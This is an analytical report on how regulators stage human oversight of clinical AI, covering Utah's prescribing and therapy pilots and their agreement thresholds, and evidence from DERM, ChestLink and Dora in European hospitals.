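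If 100 patients each receive one prescription, the AI can pass with up to five disagreements. An AI with a true agreement rate of 92% would pass about 18% of the time, and one with exactly 95% would pass about 62% of the time. The hard-stop condition is tested on even fewer patients, because the AI can miss a hard stop only in patients who should trigger one. If there are ten such patients and the AI stops them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. Serious reactions to acne creams are rare, so seeing none would be weak evidence that the AI's judgment is sound.

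Adding a second physician improves on the earlier pilots, because two opinions on every case can show how often physicians disagree with each other. But the pilot needs a rule for split decisions. If each physician agrees with 95 of 100 prescriptions, both may agree with as few as 90.

### Why a first prescription is harder to check

A first prescription, unlike a renewal, cannot rely on an earlier clinician's decision. The reviewer has to consider whether the patient has acne, how severe it is, which drug suits it and whether that drug is safe for them.

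Rosacea, for example, causes red bumps on the face like acne, but tretinoin can irritate it. Unlike Doctronic's reviewers, Nolla's can judge the diagnosis from the photographs themselves. But poor lighting can hide the small blackheads that help distinguish acne from rosacea, and a face scan doesn't show acne on the back or chest.

Doctors usually avoid tretinoin during pregnancy but consider azelaic acid acceptable. The hard stop protects a patient who knows she is pregnant and reports it. A patient who hopes to conceive next month could truthfully answer that she isn't pregnant, but a careful physician might still prefer azelaic acid for her. The reviewer can take this into account only if the questionnaire asks about her plans.

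Two competent physicians may also choose different treatments when they agree on everything else. One may start with tretinoin because it helps prevent new blocked pores, and another with azelaic acid because it is usually gentler. The reviewer cannot quickly find out who was right, because topical treatments often take two or three months to work fully. A four-week first stage could end before the patients know whether theirs has helped.

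### Same drug, acceptable drug or no objection

Suppose the AI prescribes tretinoin to a man with mild acne and sensitive skin. The reviewing physician would have chosen azelaic acid but considers tretinoin reasonable. This counts as agreement if the AI only has to choose an acceptable drug, but not if it has to choose the same drug as the physician.

A looser rule counts every prescription that the physician does not stop. A physician might think a cream is a poor choice but let it through because it is unlikely to do harm. The table applies all three rules to 100 invented cases.

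| Physician's view of the AI's choice | Cases | Same drug | Acceptable drug | No objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have chosen it too | 62 | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Would have chosen another drug, but accepts this one | 26 | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Considers it a poor choice, but lets it through | 8 | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Stops the prescription | 4 | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
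| Agreement rate | | 62% | 88% | 96% |

The same AI would pass a 95% threshold only under the no-objection rule.

The same-drug rule is too strict for acne. Suppose that, for a certain kind of patient, 60% of physicians would choose tretinoin, 30% a product containing clindamycin and 10% azelaic acid. Two physicians picked at random would choose the same drug only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). An AI that always chose tretinoin would match a physician 60% of the time, and no AI could do better on these patients without knowing which physician would review each case.

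The no-objection rule is too lenient, because an AI could give everyone a mild cream and rarely provoke an objection. The acceptable-drug rule is the most sensible of the three, but its results need a baseline. If five of the eight medicines are acceptable for a typical patient, an AI that chose at random would score 62.5%.

Nolla's drug list is short enough to make a better method practical. Each physician could mark all eight medicines as preferred, acceptable or unsuitable before seeing the AI's choice. The Office could then calculate the same-drug rate, the acceptable-drug rate and the random baseline from one review. It would still need a rule for compounded medicines, since a mixture of tretinoin and clindamycin only partly matches a physician's choice of tretinoin alone.

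Holland & Knight describe Nolla's threshold as concordance between the AI's prescriptions and the reviewing physician's determinations, which could fit any of the three rules. The company's own claims are no clearer. ASCO AI in Oncology reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. Digital Trends' *A US state just approved an AI doctor* puts the figure at more than 97%, with "minor adjustments" in the remaining cases. A company could count an adjustment as agreement, and claim 100%, if it means a lower strength of the same cream, but a change to a different drug is a disagreement under the same-drug rule.

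Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That is far more than stage one will provide, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the definition of agreement or the reviewers' instructions. If the cases came from Nolla's earlier service, the clinicians may have seen the AI's plan before forming their own opinion.

### August AI and Expect Fitness

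August AI's pilot is closer to Doctronic's. Its system checks the patient's identity, compares the request with Surescripts data and screens for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. It may then refill a maintenance drug for a stable adult, under the same limits as Doctronic's AI on refill length, dose changes and controlled substances. Licensed prescribers again check refills in advance at first, and afterwards in later phases.

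Expect Fitness offers pelvic floor therapy to women with urinary incontinence, pelvic pain or problems after childbirth. According to Holland & Knight, its platform uses a questionnaire to assign diagnosis codes and drafts a home exercise plan from them. Licensed physical therapists review the plans in the first phase. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, told KPCW that the system would let a small number of remote therapists help more patients at home.

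A mistaken diagnosis could harm the patient here even though no drug is involved. Pelvic floor muscles can be too weak or too tense, and strengthening exercises may make tense muscles worse. A therapist who reads only the questionnaire cannot examine the patient to find out which problem they have.

Exercise plans also leave more room for disagreement than a list of eight medicines. Suppose a plan has six parts, such as the choice of exercises and the number of repetitions, and a therapist agrees with each part 95% of the time. If the judgments are independent, the therapist would agree with the whole plan only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). The agreement rate therefore depends heavily on whether the therapist scores the whole plan or each part.

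August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before reducing human review. The published summaries give no agreement threshold for either company. The FAQ describes the 95% standard as part of the oversight of care pathway pilots, which include Expect Fitness, but it explains the stages in terms of prescriptions.

### The two health systems

Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health signed master agreements that cover data privacy, AI governance and other general terms. The agreements let them test AI tools and report their findings to the state. They had not chosen particular uses when the state announced the agreements, so this part of the program has no phases or thresholds to assess yet.

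Margaret Busse, who heads the Utah Department of Commerce, told KPCW that most patients in the state would probably encounter the tools through these health systems. Dan Liljenquist, Intermountain's chief strategy officer, said up to 40% of current providers could retire by 2035 and described AI as a bridge to a new model of care. Jim Hotaling of University of Utah Health said the tools could improve care if a human remained in the loop.

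The health systems could produce better evidence than the startups. They hold patients' records and often see the same people again, so they could check whether an AI's decision led to harm. They could also compare those patients with similar patients whose clinicians decided without AI.

### What the state changed

The newer agreements are stricter. Nolla's adds a second reviewing physician and prevents the AI from advancing if it misses a hard stop. Its final sample is at least 10%, whereas Doctronic's contract allows 5%. The Office also bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires free telehealth access to a physician at any hour in the diagnosis and treatment pilots. Outside auditors will examine decision logs and test the safeguards.

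The state now consults more people before it approves a pilot. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, an AI working group from the Medical Licensing Board meets with the Office regularly. The Office has also invited health professionals to join a roster of reviewers and states on its *Contact Us* page that they don't need a Utah license.

The Office says in its FAQ that the scrutiny is heavier because starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than continuing one. Boyd told KPCW that acne was common and comparatively low risk, and that August AI's terms drew on lessons from the earlier refill pilot.

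Some of Nolla's terms are looser than Legion's, and neither explanation accounts for them. Nolla's threshold is 95%, compared with Legion's 98% and 99%, and its first stage includes 100 patients instead of 250. A lower threshold is reasonable if physicians differ more about first treatments than about renewals. The smaller first stage is harder to justify, because a second physician may catch errors that the first one missed but cannot find a problem that none of the 100 patients has.

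### Objections and status

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said AI should not practice medicine on its own. He argued that if it did, it should meet the same high standards as human doctors, and he doubted that it could. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, replied that acne creams and gels carry much less risk than many other drugs. HealthDay lists redness, dryness and peeling as their most likely side effects. The low risk is a good reason to start with acne, but success with acne would be weak evidence that AI could safely prescribe more dangerous drugs. Fadul hopes to extend the service to patients aged 13 and older and said Nolla was also exploring birth control.

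Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needed FDA review before launch. She also questioned whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe at all. The Office says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority, which leaves both questions open.

Nolla argues that the service will help people who cannot easily see a dermatologist. According to 890 KDXU, the company says that the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have none. But family doctors and ordinary telehealth services can also prescribe these creams, so many patients would not have to wait that long for treatment.

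Some of the people involved also have an interest in the results. Fadul advises Nolla and belongs to the physician team that oversees the pilot. The reviewer chosen by the Medical Licensing Board should be a useful check on that team. If Nolla earns money from the compounded medicines, it has a reason to prescribe them even when a cheaper standard cream would do, so the Office should track how often the AI prescribes them.

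None of the three pilots had published results by early November 2026. August AI and Expect Fitness had not begun their pilots when ASCO AI in Oncology reported on them on October 8. Under Nolla's minimum stage lengths, its AI could not issue prescriptions alone before November 2 or reach the sampling stage before December 28. As of December 2026, it was unconfirmed whether Nolla had left stage one.

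## European systems that moved from supervised to autonomous use

Utah's pilots judge an AI mainly by whether a physician agrees with it. A later biopsy or examination can show that both were wrong, and some evidence from such follow-up exists for European systems. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, sorts suspected skin cancers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports normal chest X-rays. Dora, made by Ufonia, telephones patients after cataract surgery.

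DERM's staging is the best documented, in papers and official guidance. Only the company and the trade press describe ChestLink's stages. Researchers have published a study of supervised Dora calls, but searches found no published rule for ending the supervision.

### DERM's second read

Family doctors in England refer patients with suspicious skin lesions to an urgent pathway, although most of these patients do not have cancer. At hospitals that use DERM, staff photograph each lesion using a smartphone with a magnifying lens. DERM then labels the lesion as one of three skin cancers, one of three precancerous or atypical types, or benign. It assigns the most dangerous label that fits, even if a harmless one is more likely. If it labels all of a patient's lesions benign, it recommends discharge from the urgent pathway. Everyone else goes on to a hospital dermatologist.

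Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, some of whom worked for Skin Analytics, describe DERM's use at NHS trusts in Birmingham and West Suffolk from July 2021 to October 2022 in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023). The device's certification did not require a human check, but a consultant dermatologist working with the company reviewed every recommended discharge within 48 hours. This "second read" took place before the decision was issued and covered only decisions that could send a patient with cancer home. If the dermatologist overturned a discharge, a hospital dermatologist assessed the case.

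Skin Analytics introduced a new version of DERM in April 2022. The table combines the two trusts' results.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| DERM recommended discharge | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Second reader agreed | 978 (63%) | 1,049 (59%) |
| Second reader overturned | 583 | 734 |
| Cancers found among overturned cases | 12 | 0 |

Version B had the lower agreement rate but the better safety record, so ranking the two versions by agreement would have put them in the wrong order. Neither version reached the 95% agreement rate that Utah requires of Nolla.

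The second readers probably overturned so many discharges out of caution, since a needless referral does far less harm than a missed melanoma. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 270 of the 734 overturned version B cases after their own remote review.

Some misses came mainly from the choice of lesions to assess. Version A labelled two deposits of melanoma beneath the skin as benign, but the skin above them looked normal, and a later review concluded that staff should not have sent these lesions to DERM.

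### When DERM and the dermatologist are both wrong

A biopsy is independent of both the AI and the second reader, but only some patients had one. Thomas and colleagues counted a lesion as cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it, but accepted a dermatologist's opinion that a lesion was benign. If DERM and the dermatologist both classified a melanoma as benign, the case could enter the data as a correct decision.

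Suppose biopsies confirm 100 cancers, of which DERM referred 96. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers it catches, appears to be 96%. If another 3 patients had cancer but were sent home by both DERM and the second reader, its true sensitivity is 96 out of 103, or 93%.

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which affects nearly all skin cancer research because doctors can't ethically biopsy every harmless-looking mole. They partly addressed it by looking for patients who returned with the same lesion and turned out to have cancer. They found none among those discharged after an assessment by version A or B.

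This is reassuring, but their measure of the service's sensitivity counted a cancer as missed only if the patient returned within six months, and some skin cancers grow slowly. The search could also miss patients who went to another hospital. Linking every discharged patient to pathology records across the country would find more of these cases. Someone would still have to judge whether each cancer was present at the first visit. Skin Analytics asks a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert to make that judgment.

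Follow-up can also reveal human mistakes. Four patients first seen before July 2021 had returned with the same lesion and a cancer diagnosis. DERM had either referred these patients or excluded them from assessment, so apparently the AI had not mistakenly discharged them.

NHS England's *Exploring the future* calls for hospitals to text patients six months after an AI discharge, reminding them to check the lesion and explaining how to return. The message can help a patient who notices a change, but if a patient ignores it, the hospital does not learn whether the AI was right.

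### Four cancers that DERM called benign

Hospital dermatologists in North West England studied DERM's first three months in their department, starting in November 2024. Their paper, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), reports on 1,230 lesions. An independent dermatologist reviewed 311 of the AI's diagnoses, discharged 231 patients and sent 80 to the clinic. Without this review, four of those 80 would have been sent home with cancers that DERM had labelled benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas, which are usually less dangerous.

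Earnshaw and colleagues consider this number consistent with earlier research, but it is well above the zero misses in 1,783 recommended discharges for version B. If the true rates were equal, all four known misses would fall in the smaller group only about once in 2,000 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The hospitals may have differed in their patients, the quality of their photographs or how readily they took biopsies. Good results at one hospital are therefore not enough to show that DERM will be equally safe at another.

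Biopsies also revealed the dermatologists' errors. Of 353 biopsied lesions, about 148 were cancers. DERM identified 95.3% of these as cancer (7 misses), compared with 88.5% for the dermatologists' leading diagnosis (17 misses). The paper does not report how many cancers both missed, but its P value of 0.006 is consistent with about six, assuming an exact version of the test. If agreement on whether the lesion was cancer had been the only measure, these shared misses would have counted in DERM's favor. The dermatologists were still suspicious enough to biopsy these lesions, even though cancer was not their leading diagnosis.

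The biopsied lesions were unusually suspicious, so the rates do not apply to all referrals. DERM correctly cleared 21% of the noncancerous ones, compared with 61% for the dermatologists. It named the exact condition in 28.6% of the 318 biopsied lesions that had gone straight to the clinic, compared with 61.6% for the dermatologists. Much of this gap exists because DERM is designed to give the most dangerous plausible label. But Earnshaw and colleagues worry that wrong labels could influence the dermatologists who see them, and suggest showing only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign".

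They conclude that removing human review may be premature. Thomas and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion from the Birmingham and West Suffolk results.

### What removing the second read saves and costs

NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) gives one of the main arguments for autonomous use, a comparison of negative predictive values (the share of "not melanoma" decisions that are correct). DERM scored 99.8%, and dermatologists who saw patients in person scored 98.9% in published studies. The white paper proposes a target of 99% for such systems.

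That target is easier to reach than it sounds because melanoma is rare. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* reports that the analysis of DERM covered 33,693 lesions, of which 835, or about 2.5%, were melanomas. A system that declared all of them free of melanoma would score 97.5%. A system that correctly cleared 80% of the other lesions could miss about 31% of the melanomas and still reach 99%. On the same assumptions, DERM, which scored 99.8%, would have missed about 6%. A minimum sensitivity would be a better standard, because a future system could meet the current target and be far less safe than DERM.

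Thomas and colleagues suggest, as an example, removing the second read only after an AI has met its target sensitivity for at least six months at two or more sites. They would judge the AI against confirmed cancers rather than by how often a dermatologist agrees with it.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) includes an outside estimate that if DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, a second read could raise this to about 98%. Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, estimates in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* that dropping the second read would save about £60,000 and the equivalent of 900 hospital dermatology appointments for every 10,000 urgent referrals.

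These figures give a rough cost for each extra cancer found by the second read. About a quarter of lesions are unsuitable for DERM, which leaves roughly 7,500 of the 10,000 referrals. If 6% of these are cancers, as is usual on the urgent pathway, DERM alone would miss about 22 of the 450 cancers, while DERM with a second read would miss 9. The second read would find 13 or 14 more cancers, and finding each one would need about £4,400 and 67 appointments.

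That may be worthwhile for an early melanoma but less so for a slow-growing basal cell carcinoma. Thomas and colleagues note that about a quarter of melanomas turn up among routine referrals and follow-up appointments, so time spent on second reads could delay another patient's diagnosis.

Ending the second read also makes DERM harder to monitor. The 12 cancer cases that version A would have discharged were found because a dermatologist overturned its decisions. Without that check, a missed cancer enters the data only if the patient returns or someone searches other records, so measured sensitivity could rise even if the AI got no better. A summary of a conference abstract by Zaman, Fearfield and Thomas reports that one NHS service began autonomous use in December 2024 and has since assessed 10,737 cases with a sensitivity of 97.3%. The reliability of that figure depends on how thoroughly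 the service followed up the patients it discharged. Continuing the second read for a random sample of cases would help detect missed cancers.

### NICE's conditions

NICE's draft *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (August 2024) proposed requiring more research on DERM before the NHS could use it. After formal challenges, a review panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments. The panel concluded that following the framework would have meant recommending DERM for use while more evidence was collected. NICE changed its advice accordingly on May 1, 2025. The reversal was based on how the committee should have weighed the risks and benefits, not on a new finding about accuracy.

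The recommendation lasts three years and has several conditions:

- Skin Analytics must arrange to collect the missing evidence and confirm each year that this is happening.
- Hospitals must monitor DERM's performance regularly.
- A health professional must review DERM's decisions for patients with black or brown skin.
- Hospitals should add other safeguards when necessary, such as a second read for everyone.

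NICE may withdraw the recommendation if the company doesn't produce the evidence. The main missing evidence is a direct comparison of DERM with dermatologists who assess photographs without AI. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) reported that DERM caught 94% of cancers and such dermatologists caught 97%. The 95% confidence interval for DERM ran from 84.7% to 98.1%, so it might miss anywhere from about one cancer in 50 to more than one in seven. NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, but noted that no study had tested whether the two were equivalent.

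The condition on skin color exists because the evidence includes few cancers in darker skin. Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for only 94 lesions in patients with the two darkest skin types, and only one was an invasive skin cancer. DERM referred it correctly, but a single case shows almost nothing about sensitivity. Skin Analytics says its platform can automatically send these patients to a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them. This depends on staff recording skin type, which they did not do for 44% of the lesions in the same study.

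NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and says they can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". It sets no minimum number of cases and no limit on missed cancers. Skin Analytics says the early period helps staff learn to take good photographs and apply the exclusion rules. That is useful because mistakes in either can lead to missed cancers, but an outsider cannot use "local confidence" to check whether a hospital moved too soon.

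### Dermatologists' objections and DERM's status

The British Association of Dermatologists issued letters about AI for urgent skin cancer referrals in December 2022 and March 2023. In its *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022), Skin Analytics said it was "extremely disappointed" and had tried for two years to contact the Association, including by inviting it to see DERM's performance data. The company's *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023) cited delays, with 11% of urgent skin cancer patients waiting more than four weeks for a first assessment. Long waits are a good reason to try AI, but they are not evidence that a particular discharge is safe.

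By July 2025, the British Association of Dermatologists conditionally supported AI. In *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK’s most common cancer* (2025), it asked for clearer regulation, more diverse data and better training for clinicians. Rubeta Matin, who chairs its AI working group, said the Association was keen to see whether AI could safely reduce the number of patients dermatologists must see, but that better services were "not inevitable".

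Clinical experts also warned NICE that patients with inflammatory skin disease could wait longer for treatment. DERM recognizes only a few kinds of harmless lesion, so these patients might be correctly cleared of cancer but leave the urgent pathway without a diagnosis and join a slower queue. Lay members of the committee preferred in-person examinations and worried that patients would not trust a discharge by AI alone.

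NICE last reviewed the guidance on March 17, 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. DERM holds a Class III CE mark, the European certification for the highest-risk devices, which meets NHS England's requirement for autonomous diagnosis. By mid-2026, Skin Analytics' *Helping more people survive skin cancer* claimed more than 40 NHS partners and over 250,000 patient assessments, although another company page lists 25 partners. Neither partner count separates the hospitals that use DERM autonomously from those that keep a second read.

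### ChestLink's audit of old X-rays

ChestLink issues a final report only when it classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, and radiologists report the rest. *Autonomous Radiology AI*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, therefore uses the term "partial autonomy" instead of the manufacturer's "fully autonomous".

HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* describes a three-stage deployment of ChestLink. In the first stage, which Utah's pilots lack, ChestLink processes the hospital's past X-rays, before handling any new patients, to show how much of that hospital's work it could take over. In the second, according to Oxipit, ChestLink runs in the background while radiologists report as usual, and staff from the company and the hospital examine every mismatch. In the third, ChestLink reports autonomously,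 with periodic audits.

Suppose ChestLink marks 1,800 of 10,000 old X-rays as normal, and the original reports mention an abnormality in 20 of them. Radiologists can reread those 20 and decide whether the AI or the report was right before any patient is at risk. This comparison cannot reveal an abnormality that both the AI and the original radiologist missed. Because the X-rays are old, the hospital could look for such cases by checking which of the 1,800 patients later developed lung cancer and rereading their images. Oxipit's account describes the comparison with radiologists' reports but not this extra step.

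The original reports are an imperfect standard. In a Finnish study of 9,579 X-rays, Oxipit (2022) reports that 4,451 were normal according to the original reports and 4,644 after a consensus reading. Oxipit gives ChestLink's sensitivity as 99.8% and specificity as 36.4%. If these are the shares of abnormal and normal X-rays that ChestLink sorted correctly, it missed about 10 of 4,935 abnormal X-rays and cleared about 1,690 of 4,644 normal ones.

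A University of Copenhagen group tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that ChestLink could have handled up to 28% of the normal X-rays, and that the lead researcher, Louis Plesner, said the group found no major mistakes. ChestLink can have cleared at most 428 normal X-rays (28% of 1,529), so by the rule of three a major-mistake rate of 0.7% would still be possible. The figure was 28% in Denmark but 36% in Finland, so a hospital would also want to test ChestLink on its own images first.

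AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger British study that compared ChestLink with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays. The large sample makes the estimated agreement rate precise, but abnormalities missed by both ChestLink and the clinicians would still count as agreement.

According to Sectra's *Oxipit*, ChestLink has had a Class IIb CE mark for autonomous chest X-ray analysis since 2022, and Sectra, a medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026. If NHS England applied its skin cancer AI rule to X-rays, that CE mark alone would not be enough for autonomous use. The number of hospitals where ChestLink reports without a radiologist was unconfirmed as of December 2026.

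### Dora's supervised telephone calls

Dora asks patients about their symptoms after routine cataract surgery and decides whether they need further care. The optometry magazine OT (2024) reports that researchers at NHS trusts in Oxford and London recruited 225 patients, of whom 202 received a call about three weeks after surgery. An ophthalmologist listened to each conversation live and judged the same symptoms without knowing Dora's decision. According to the trial's ISRCTN registration, the clinician could interrupt if Dora failed to collect enough information.

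The ophthalmologist could ask a question Dora had missed while the patient was still on the line, whereas Doctronic's reviewers read a finished history. But once the ophthalmologist interrupted, the call no longer tested Dora alone. According to JoVE's summary of the paper, 96.5% of calls were autonomous, so about seven of the 202 were not.

Dora flagged 94% of the patients who needed further care according to the ophthalmologist (sensitivity) and cleared 86% of those who did not (specificity). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.758 to 0.970. These are strong results for a telephone interview, but the ophthalmologist heard the same answers as Dora, so both could have cleared a patient whose eye pressure had risen without causing symptoms.

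The London trust examined all its cataract patients in person shortly after the call, which made it possible to find such cases. An agreement rate between Dora and the examination would be more informative than one between Dora and the listener, but measuring it would require keeping, for at least some patients, the appointment that Dora is meant to replace.

*Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* evaluates a Dutch version of the system one week after surgery. The system correctly identified 36 patients (41.4%) as having no clinical concerns, who could therefore have avoided a call from a clinician. Early automated calls may save less work than later ones if more patients still have symptoms while the eye heals.

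The British study was publicly funded, according to Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *Artificial intelligence can enhance patient care after cataract surgery*. MKUH, the NHS hospital trust in Milton Keynes, has also tried Dora for follow-up calls. Dora's regulatory class and the number of hospitals using it without live supervision were unconfirmed as of December 2026.
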